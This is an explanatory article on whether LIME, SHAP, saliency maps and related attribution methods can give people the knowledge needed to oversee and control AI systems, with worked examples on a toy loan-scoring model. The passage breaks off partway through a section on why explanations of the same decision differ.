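# LIME, SHAP and saliency maps as evidence that an AI system can be controlled

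## What a local explanation is and what control requires

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual decisions of a machine-learning model. Given one input and the model's output for it, the method gives each part of the input a number showing how much it contributed to the output. The main methods are LIME, SHAP and a family of image techniques called saliency maps. They belong to explainable AI (XAI), a research field that tries to make complex models understandable to people. They also matter to anyone responsible for controlling an AI system, who needs some way of knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next.

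### Why people cannot simply read the model

A trained model is a function, a rule that takes an input and returns an output. Suppose a bank's model takes four facts about a loan applicant (income, existing debt, years in the current job and district of residence) and returns the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 0.70. If the model is a plain weighted sum, a person can see how it treats income by looking up the weight on income. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

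A large neural network allows no such look-up. It consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies the outputs of the units before it by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A weight deep inside the network therefore multiplies a quantity that has no name, and the effect of changing it depends on the other weights and on the input. Programmers choose the number of layers and the training algorithm. But Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) points out that the structure that determines behaviour emerges during training, across millions or even billions of parameter values that nobody wrote. Even in very basic networks, the raw weights are meaningless to a reader, according to the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE) report *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023).

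This kind of opacity exists even when nothing is kept secret. An engineer who has every parameter can compute the output for any input and still be unable to state the rule the model follows. The companies that build the largest models are in much the same position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that every frontier lab now has a team whose mission is to work out what its own AI is doing.

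### Post-hoc, local and global explanations

One way to make a model's decisions understandable is to build a model simple enough to follow. A decision tree for loans, for example, is a short series of yes-or-no questions about things like income and debt, and an applicant's path through the questions explains her result. The alternative is to keep the complex model and compute an explanation afterwards with a separate procedure that leaves the model unchanged. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps all produce explanations of this type, which are called post-hoc explanations. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) treats transparency and post-hoc explanation as competing notions of interpretability, and criticizes many papers for declaring their models interpretable without explaining what they meant.

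Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns the model's output on one input, while a global explanation describes its behaviour over all inputs or a whole population of them. In CERRE's examples, an applicant who asks why the bank turned her down wants a local explanation, and the leaflet in a box of medicine, which lists active molecules, dosages and side effects, is closer to a global one. A global explanation can still be incomplete. Kästner and Crook mention the partial dependence plot, a curve that shows how a model's output changes on average with one feature. It describes the model as a whole but leaves out almost everything about how the model works.

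A feature attribution is a local explanation in numerical form. Suppose the average applicant scores 0.80 and one applicant scores 0.55, so the bank refuses her. An attribution might assign −0.20 to her income, −0.08 to her debt, +0.04 to her years in the job and −0.01 to her district. These add up to −0.25, the difference between her score and the average, and most readers would conclude that income was the main reason. When the input is an image, the features are pixels or patches of pixels, and software can display the numbers as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map.

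### Where the methods came from

Saliency maps for deep networks date from 2013. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network that sorted photographs into a thousand classes and computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the image, which measures how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010 for another kind of classifier. Their aim was to rank pixels by influence on the score, and they used the ranking to locate the object in the picture, although the training images were labelled only with what they contained, not where it was. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that with so little insight into how these networks achieved their results, building better ones came down to trial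 and error. One of their remedies was an occlusion test, which covers part of an image and records what happens to the classification.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier, whatever its internal workings, by fitting a simple model to its behaviour around one input. In the paper's first illustration, a doctor's software predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can use medical knowledge to decide whether to trust the prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also expected explanations to expose faulty models. They cite a dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the outcome to be predicted. This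 would be hard to spot from the data and predictions alone, but the ID number would appear in an explanation.

The same paper distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. Ribeiro and colleagues said that explaining one prediction is not enough for trust in the model, and that an explanation can match the model near one input without matching it elsewhere. To help people assess the model as a whole, they proposed an algorithm that selects a varied, representative set of cases, with explanations, for a person to inspect.

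SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) followed in 2017, when practitioners had several attribution methods but little guidance on which to prefer. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods shared one mathematical form. They listed three properties they considered desirable and proved that, among attributions of that form, only those given by a formula from game theory have all three. They argued that users who interpret a model's output correctly can trust it to the right degree, see how to improve the model and learn about the process it models.

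### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input, the random seed or some arbitrary setting changes slightly. For example, two loan applicants who differ by one euro of income might both be refused. An attribution that puts the first refusal down to income and the second down to debt is unstable. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, use the word in this sense, for explanations that contradict each other where one would expect them to agree.

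Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025), a survey, gives an example of an explanation that is plausible but may not be faithful. The explanation that a model recognised a cat by its whiskers and tail sounds right because a person would look for those features, but the model may have responded to patterns of texture instead.

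Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome here. The judge cannot check its faithfulness by studying it more closely, because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model and so loses something, and the useful question is whether it is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure this. They cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. *Enhancing Understanding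 of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### What control requires

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that writers on AI risk often use the word "control" without defining it. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. This definition is broad enough to cover schoolteachers and political parties. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) focuses more on the AI system, and places loss of control at the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour.

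People control an AI system if they can anticipate its behaviour, notice when it goes wrong, and change or stop it. The bank has control of its loan model if its staff can predict roughly how it will treat self-employed applicants, find out when it starts refusing people for bad reasons, and then overrule it, retrain it or switch it off.

The European Union's AI Act requires much the same abilities. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, override its outputs and stop it. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, and the article mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" in this context. LIME and SHAP are such tools.

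In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to make a difference to the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the right intentions. An attribution could help only with knowledge, since it gives her neither a means of stopping the system nor the will to use it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that suitable explanations could improve an overseer's knowledge. What she needs to know includes the risks, the ways of intervening and the effects each intervention would have. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) add the system's boundary conditions, meaning the limits beyond which it stops being competent.

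### Claims about a decision and claims about a disposition

Much of this knowledge concerns cases that have not come up yet. Philosophers call the property at stake a disposition, a standing tendency to behave in a certain way whenever certain conditions hold. To ascribe a disposition to a system is to make a claim about what it would do under those conditions. A fragile glass, for example, has the disposition to shatter when struck, even if nothing ever strikes it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) explains, an object need never display a disposition in order to have it. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) states the textbook formula, that a fragile thing is one that would break if struck and an irascible man is one who would become angry if provoked, before rejecting it as too simple. The formula gives the wrong answer in cases such as a fragile glass in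 thick packing material, but it is good enough to show what sort of claim a disposition involves.

Someone could make two claims about the bank's model: "the system refused this loan mainly because of the applicant's income" and "this system never uses district against an applicant".

The statement about income concerns something that has already happened. "Because of income" suggests that a better income would have raised the score, but only for that one applicant. The statement about district covers everyone who might ever apply. It means that the system would never refuse an applicant whom it would have accepted from another district, with everything else about her the same. One possible exception makes the statement false, even if that person never applies. In the attribution above, district received −0.01. A supervisor would want to know whether that small figure is any guide to the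 next applicant, or to an applicant from a part of the country where the bank has no branch yet.

People who want to control a system mostly need statements like the one about district. Kästner and Crook tie safety to knowledge of a system's dispositions, because that knowledge lets people anticipate how the system might respond to new inputs. An attribution, however, starts from a single decision. Can it support a claim about what happened in that case, a claim about what the system would do in others, or both?

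A regulator who wants to use a bank's attribution to gain some control over its model first needs the attribution to be reproducible, so that a second run, or a reasonable change of settings, gives much the same answer. The attribution must also be true of the model, however sensible it looks to a loan officer. If the bank has reasons to prefer one explanation to another, she needs a way to verify the one it gives her. A finding about district, unlike one about a single refused loan, must also hold for cases that nobody has examined. Finally, people must be able to use the result to predict the model's next decision better than before, or to find and correct a fault. A faithful explanation still fails if its reader misunderstands it, so Bove and colleagues make an explanation's success depend on the user as much as on the model and the explanation method.

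## How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are computed

The main attribution methods are short calculations, and a model with three inputs is enough to show how most of them work. Suppose a bank computes a risk score from three yes-or-no facts about an applicant:

f = x₁ + x₂·x₃

Here x₁ is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, x₂ is 1 if she lives in a certain district, and x₃ is 1 if she applied through a broker. Each is 0 otherwise, and a higher score means a greater risk. A missed payment always adds one point. Living in the district adds one point only for people who applied through a broker, because for everyone else the product x₂·x₃ is 0.

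Ana has missed a payment, lives in the district and used a broker, so her input is (1,1,1) and her score is 2. Bea has also missed a payment and lives in the district, but she applied directly, so her input is (1,1,0) and her score is 1. The baseline for both is an applicant with input (0,0,0), who scores 0.

### LIME

LIME needs only the model's outputs. It starts by redescribing the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise, each either present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues used the words of a text, and for images they used super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. The program makes perturbed copies of the input by switching off a random selection of parts (removing words, greying out patches), runs the model on every copy and records the outputs. Each copy z gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original input x:

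π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The number σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls. LIME then looks for the linear model g that comes closest to the recorded outputs, which means minimising the weighted sum of squared errors:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

LIME allows at most K features in g because a linear model with hundreds of terms would be hard to read. It picks the features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then uses least squares to fit their coefficients, which are the attribution.

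The bank's score has only eight possible inputs, so there is no need to sample. Leave out the weights and the limit K for a moment, and fit a linear model to all eight. In a complete set of inputs like this one, the least-squares coefficient of a feature is the average change in output when that feature goes from 0 to 1. A missed payment always adds 1. The district adds 1 in the half of the cases with a broker and 0 in the other half, which averages to 0.5, and the same goes for the broker. The result is:

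g = −0.25 + x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃

This model is wrong by 0.25 at all eight inputs, because no weighted sum can reproduce the product. It gives Ana 1.75 instead of 2 and Bea 1.25 instead of 1. It also gives both women the same attribution, (1, 0.5, 0.5), because all eight inputs count equally whichever woman's prediction it explains.

The weights make the fit local. Suppose that every fact that differs from Bea's application cuts an input's weight to a quarter. Four-fifths of the total weight then falls on direct applications, where the district has no effect, and the coefficients become 1, 0.2 and 0.8. For Ana they become 1, 0.8 and 0.8. If the weight falls off more steeply still, Bea's coefficients approach 1, 0, 1. (The version of LIME for text only ever removes things. It would never turn Bea's direct application into a broker application, and so it would have nothing to report about brokers.)

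Most of LIME's computing time goes to running the model being explained. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by an image network took about ten minutes. They also identified cases that LIME cannot handle. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", the presence or absence of patches will not explain why. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no sparse linear model that fits, although the size of the fitting error gives the user some warning.

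### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP relies on a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing Shapley values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first proposed using it to explain model predictions in 2010. The features are the members, and v(S) stands for the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i, out of d features in all, is:

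φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the marginal contribution, the change in output when i is added to the known features in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding a feature, over all the orders in which the features could be added.

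For Ana, the calculation starts from the three zeros and switches her facts on one at a time. The missed payment adds 1 in every order. Her district adds 1 if the broker is already switched on and 0 otherwise. The broker comes before the district in three of the six possible orders, so the district's average is 0.5. The broker's average is 0.5 for the same reason. Ana's Shapley values are therefore 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to her score of 2.

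Bea's broker value is 0, the same as the baseline's, so switching it "on" changes nothing. Her district is therefore never combined with a broker and contributes nothing. Her values are 1, 0 and 0.

The difficulty is the number of sets. Three features have 8 subsets, but thirty have about a billion. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, gets the same values from a regression like LIME's. They pointed out that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb and do not generally lead to Shapley values, and they proved that the following weights do:

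π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of size |S|. For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so in practice the regression must match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input. Ana's other six subsets all have weight 1/3. Her coefficients are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, as in the unweighted fit, but the intercept is now 0 instead of −0.25, so the fitted model gives her true score.

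With many features, KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values from a sample of subsets. It needs only the model's outputs. For decision-tree models, users who can read the trees can use a faster method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report that the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact values in time that grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

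Lundberg and Lee describe three desirable properties of attributions. Local accuracy means that the attributions and the starting value add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. The proof that only Shapley values have all three properties takes v as given, so it does not settle how to choose v, which researchers have argued about at length.

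### Observational and interventional SHAP

A loan model needs a value for every feature, so the features that are not in S need substitute values. The calculations for Ana and Bea used zeros. SHAP usually takes the substitutes from data, which it can do in two ways.

Observational SHAP, also known as conditional SHAP, averages the output over applicants who share the known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

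Interventional or marginal SHAP holds the known values fixed and draws the rest from the whole population, whether or not the combination is realistic:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

When only Ana's district is known, observational SHAP fills in her broker status from people in that district, while interventional SHAP draws on all applicants. The two versions agree when the features are statistically independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP as observational but calculated the interventional version, as an approximation that assumes independence.

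Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) that the approximation is the right quantity to compute. They describe a model with two yes-or-no inputs that uses only the first, f = x₁. In the data the two inputs always agree, and each value is equally common. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between them. Under observational SHAP, learning either input is enough to know that the output is 1. Whichever input is added first gets the whole 0.5, and averaging over both orders gives each input 0.25, although the model never uses the second. Under interventional SHAP the first input gets 0.5 and the second gets 0. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so the way to measure an input's effect is to set it, as in an experiment, and leave the distribution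 of the others unchanged.

The drawback is that the model has to process inputs that could never occur, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job. *shapr* objects that the output for such a person has little practical relevance. It can also make the attributions misleading when features depend strongly on each other. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds that interventional and single-baseline methods emphasise the model's algebra too much relative to the statistics of the data. But the observational alternative needs an estimate, for every subset of features, of how the remaining features are distributed given those in the subset. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that these distributions are usually unknown, so the attribution also depends on how they are modelled. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) found that observational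 values are highly sensitive to sparse data.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice should depend on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their population averages. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost bound to happen because their model was linear in the log odds. For a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the change that the replacement produces.

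In another test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse model to it. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because it shares credit among correlated genes, including relevant ones that the model had dropped. That makes it the better choice for a biologist studying the disease. A supervisor checking whether a bank's model uses district should normally prefer interventional values, but she may also want observational ones if she suspects that the bank deleted a sensitive feature and kept close substitutes. When Chen and colleagues built a mortality model without body mass index, observational SHAP still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. They add that simply analyzing correlations can also reveal such substitutes.

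### The gradient and SmoothGrad

Gradient methods need more access than LIME or KernelSHAP, because the user must be able to differentiate the model. Simonyan and colleagues used a linear function to approximate an image network's class score near a given image. The function's weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its derivative or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. A single backward pass, as used in training, computes all the derivatives.

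If the inputs to the bank's score can be any number, not only 0 or 1, the score's derivatives are 1 for the missed payment, x₃ for the district and x₂ for the broker. For Bea this gives 1, 0, 1. The broker gets 1 even though Bea did not use one, because raising that input would raise her score. A gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, so its entries need not add up to the score. Ana's gradient, for example, is 1, 1, 1, which adds up to 3, while her score is 2.

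Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the derivatives of an image network fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They moved one image along a short line to another that looks identical to a human, and the derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly along the way. Their remedy was to add random noise to the image n times and average the resulting maps M:

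SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + noise)

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and reports little improvement beyond 50 samples, so an explanation takes about 50 backward passes. The researchers compared the maps by eye in a random sample of 200 images and judged them more coherent than those of a rival method. They acknowledged that there was no ground truth to compare with, so the more coherent maps are more plausible but not necessarily more faithful to the model.

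For Bea, SmoothGrad again gives 1, 0, 1, because the random shifts cancel out. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model. This does not hold for the average of absolute values. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, that average would be about 0.16 for Bea's district, although the actual derivative is 0.

### Integrated gradients

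A gradient can also miss a feature that plainly matters. Imagine a score that climbs from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1 however large the input gets. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, although this input is the only reason that the score is not 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

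IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Along the path from the three zeros to Ana, all three inputs equal α, which rises from 0 to 1. The derivative for her district is therefore α, which averages 0.5 over the path. Her attributions are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. For Bea, the broker input stays at 0 along the whole path, so the derivative for her district is always 0. The derivative for the broker is multiplied by a difference of 0. Her attributions are therefore 1, 0 and 0.

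Integrated gradients matches the Shapley values here too, but the two methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues take the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values split the credit equally, because the output rises only when the second of the two inputs is added, in either order. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". They also present integrated gradients as the unique path method that treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected sets of conditions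 that single the method out within a class of attribution methods.

In practice the program replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each of which requires computing one gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions add up to the change in score, and using more points if they do not. For images they used a black baseline. A black pixel matches this baseline, so it gets no attribution, even in a picture of a black ball.

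### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where in the image it responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer, where they expected filters to respond to things like parts of objects while the grid still records where those parts are. The method first averages the derivative of the class score y over all Z positions of each map Aᵏ, which gives the map a weight:

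αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ (summed over positions)

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

heat map = max(0, Σ αₖ·Aᵏ)

The bank's score has no feature maps, so this example uses a network with two filters whose weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −1. The heat map shows 2 where the filters respond with 4 and 0. If they respond with 3 and 2 elsewhere, the weighted sum there is −0.5, which the map shows as 0.

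Grad-CAM requires one forward pass, part of a backward pass, and access to an inner layer of the network. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, it produced a 14-by-14 grid, which software stretches to cover the photograph. On a picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted different regions for the two classes, while some of the finer-grained pixel methods produced nearly the same map for both. But the coarse map did not show which features of the cat region led the network to predict "tiger cat".

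### Why the answers differ

| Method | Access needed | Cost of one explanation | Ana (1,1,1) | Bea (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, equal weights | outputs | 8 runs here; LIME typically uses thousands | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | outputs | up to 2^d runs; fewer with KernelSHAP | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Gradient | derivatives | 1 backward pass | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
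| SmoothGrad (signed) | derivatives | about 50 backward passes | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | derivatives | 20 to 300 gradients | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Grad-CAM | inner layer and derivatives | 1 forward and a partial backward pass | none | none |

All of these numbers are correct, and the model is simple enough that readers can check them by hand. For Bea's broker input they range from 0 to 1 because the methods measure different things. The equal-weight fit gives the average effect of using a broker across all eight kinds of applicant. The Shapley value is the broker input's share of the difference between Bea's score and the baseline applicant's. That share is 0 because neither of them used a broker. The gradient measures how fast Bea's score would rise if the broker input began to increase.

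The gradient is useful for advising Bea to avoid brokers on her next application, while the Shapley values are useful for explaining the score she already has. The methods can disagree much more on large models, where nobody can write out the formula to see why.

### Completeness and linearity

Two properties recur in arguments for SHAP and integrated gradients. An attribution method is complete if its numbers always add up to the output minus the baseline output:

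Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(baseline)

When the baseline is a whole population, the average output replaces f(baseline). The Shapley values and integrated gradients in the table pass this test, with totals of 2 for Ana and 1 for Bea, but the gradient fails it, with totals of 3 and 2.

Linearity, as Sundararajan and colleagues define it, concerns combinations of models. If a bank averages two risk scores, the attribution for the average must be the average of the two attributions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, use a definition suited to additive models, in which every feature makes its own separate contribution:

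f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

For such a model, a linear method must give feature i the same number that it would get if fᵢ were the whole model. Add completeness and there is only one number it can be:

φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ over the baseline

In a plain weighted sum this becomes the coefficient times the distance of xᵢ from its baseline average.

This is a strong guarantee. Suppose the bank's score were x₁ + 0.5x₂. Against the zero baseline, the attribution for district would be 0.5 for every resident of the district, with or without a broker, so one explanation would show how the model treats district in general. If the model is additive but curved, for example because risk falls quickly over the first few years in a job and slowly after that, one explanation gives one point on the curve. The supervisor would need explanations at many values to trace the rest, but she could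 ignore the applicants' other features.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) cite proofs that SHAP recovers linear and additive models and that LIME recovers linear ones. They call these results reassuring sanity checks that do not cover the complex models for which people most need explanations. Observational SHAP lacks this guarantee when features are correlated. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, the model is linear, but an input it does not use still gets a SHAP value of 0.25.

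The guarantee no longer holds when the model includes the product x₂·x₃. Ana's 0.5 for district is half of the one point that district and broker produce together, and moving to another district doesn't change any applicant's score by 0.5. The attributions still add up, but you can't tell from their sum how district would affect another applicant's score.

### Language models

All these formulas assume a model that takes a fixed list of features and returns one number. A language model returns text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next, so somebody has to decide which number to explain. Suppose a bank's language model reads a case file and writes, "Decline. She missed a payment in March." A supervisor could ask for an attribution of the probability of the word "Decline", the whole answer, or only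 the second sentence.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a translation system and computed a separate attribution for the probability of each output token. The German "morgen" in the output was attributed mostly to the English "morning" in the input. This produces a table with a row for each output token, which is easy to read for a greeting but hard to read for a ten-page report. With a linear method, the table can be condensed by using log probabilities. The log probability of a fixed answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the tokens' attributions add up to the attribution for the answer. This doesn't work with the probabilities themselves, because they multiply. The model also takes its own earlier words as input, so when the supervisor asks about the second sentence, she must decide whether "Decline" counts as one of the features or as part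 of what needs explaining.

The choice between explaining a probability and explaining the raw score behind it also affects the attribution. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores when they generated images to maximise an image network's response to a class, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. An attribution for the probability of "Decline" can likewise credit words that did not raise the score for "Decline" and only lowered the score for "Approve".

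Choosing the units of the input poses a similar problem. The model receives tokens, but many are fragments of words, and a word such as "not" has little meaning apart from its neighbours. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) argues for using whole sentences, on the ground that a sentence expresses a complete thought. Larger units also shorten the sums, since twenty sentences have about a million subsets, while 400 tokens have 2^400. But if a sentence mentions both the missed payment and the district, a single score for the sentence cannot show how much each contributed.

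It is also unclear what it means for a piece of text to be absent. Deleting a sentence may leave a "she" that refers to nobody. For their text models, Sundararajan and colleagues set the numbers that represent each word to zero, and conceded that this does not correspond to any valid input.

Access to the model often limits which methods can be used. Gradient methods need the model's weights, and attributing a token's probability requires at least the probabilities, but many companies offer their best models only through a service that returns text. Rezaee and colleagues designed their method for this situation. They collect prompts and answers from the model and train a separate network to score how well the sentences of a prompt fit the sentences of an answer. Guided by these scores, another small network picks out the prompt sentences that appear to have influenced the part of the answer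 the user selects, without querying the original model again. The researchers describe the result as observational attribution, not causal modelling, so a supervisor who relies on it also relies on how well the substitute imitates the original model.

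## Why explanations of the same decision can differ

Suppose a regulator asks a bank twice why its model refused the same applicant. The first report attributes the refusal mostly to her income, the second mostly to her debt. The explanation software may have drawn a different random sample the second time. Someone may have changed a setting that determines what the explanation measures. Or the bank may have retrained the model in between, and the new model may actually rely more on debt. To find out which happened, the regulator has to vary the sample, the settings and the model one at a time.

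### Random sampling

The simplest test is to run the explanation software twice with different random seeds, keeping the model, the applicant and all other settings the same. LIME and KernelSHAP then draw different samples, and any difference between the two explanations is noise in the explainer.

Patel (2026) measured this noise in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. Patel trained a random forest on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and explained its predictions for 120 people several times. Rerunning KernelSHAP typically changed the attribution for age by 0.09 per cent of the total attribution, while rerunning LIME, with 5,000 perturbed copies per explanation, typically changed it by 0.44 per cent. Two KernelSHAP runs ranked the 12 features in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.997 (1 means an identical order),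 compared with 0.944 for LIME.

Using more samples reduces this noise but takes more computing time. The noise shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. A bank could also use the same random seed every time, which would make the explanation repeatable but leave the sampling error in place.

### The baseline

Now the model and the applicant stay the same, and the baseline changes. Ana, who has missed a payment, lives in the district and used a broker, scores 2 on the bank's formula x₁ + x₂·x₃. Three baseline applicants who all score 0 lead to three different sets of Shapley values:

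| Baseline applicant | Missed payment | District | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the district, applied directly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outside the district, used a broker | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In the district, applied directly | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 2 and contains no error or noise. Ana's district accounts for a full point when she is compared with someone who also used a broker, but her use of a broker accounts for that point when she is compared with a neighbour who applied directly.

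Common baselines include a row of zeros, the population average, a sample of the training data and, for images, a blurred copy. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two explanations with different baselines is correct, and that anyone who publishes an attribution should state the baseline. SHAP usually averages over many baseline applicants, which avoids having to pick one but combines their different results. Averaging the three rows gives Ana's district 0.5, which hides that the district's effect depends entirely on the broker.

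### How features are encoded

Someone has to decide whether a model receives a person's age as an exact number or as a range. Patel's main experiment tested how much this choice matters. It used the same trained forest, the same 120 people and the same settings for both explainers throughout, and changed only the age given to the model. Patel sorted ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, which either had equal width or held roughly equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins of equal width, for example, the model received an age of 29 for everyone under 41.

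Patel divided the change that the encoding caused in the age attribution by the variation from rerunning the same explainer on the original data. A ratio above 1 means that the encoding changed the attribution more than a rerun did.

| Age bins | KernelSHAP: change ÷ noise | LIME: change ÷ noise | People whose predicted class changed | Same class, but a large SHAP change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
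| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

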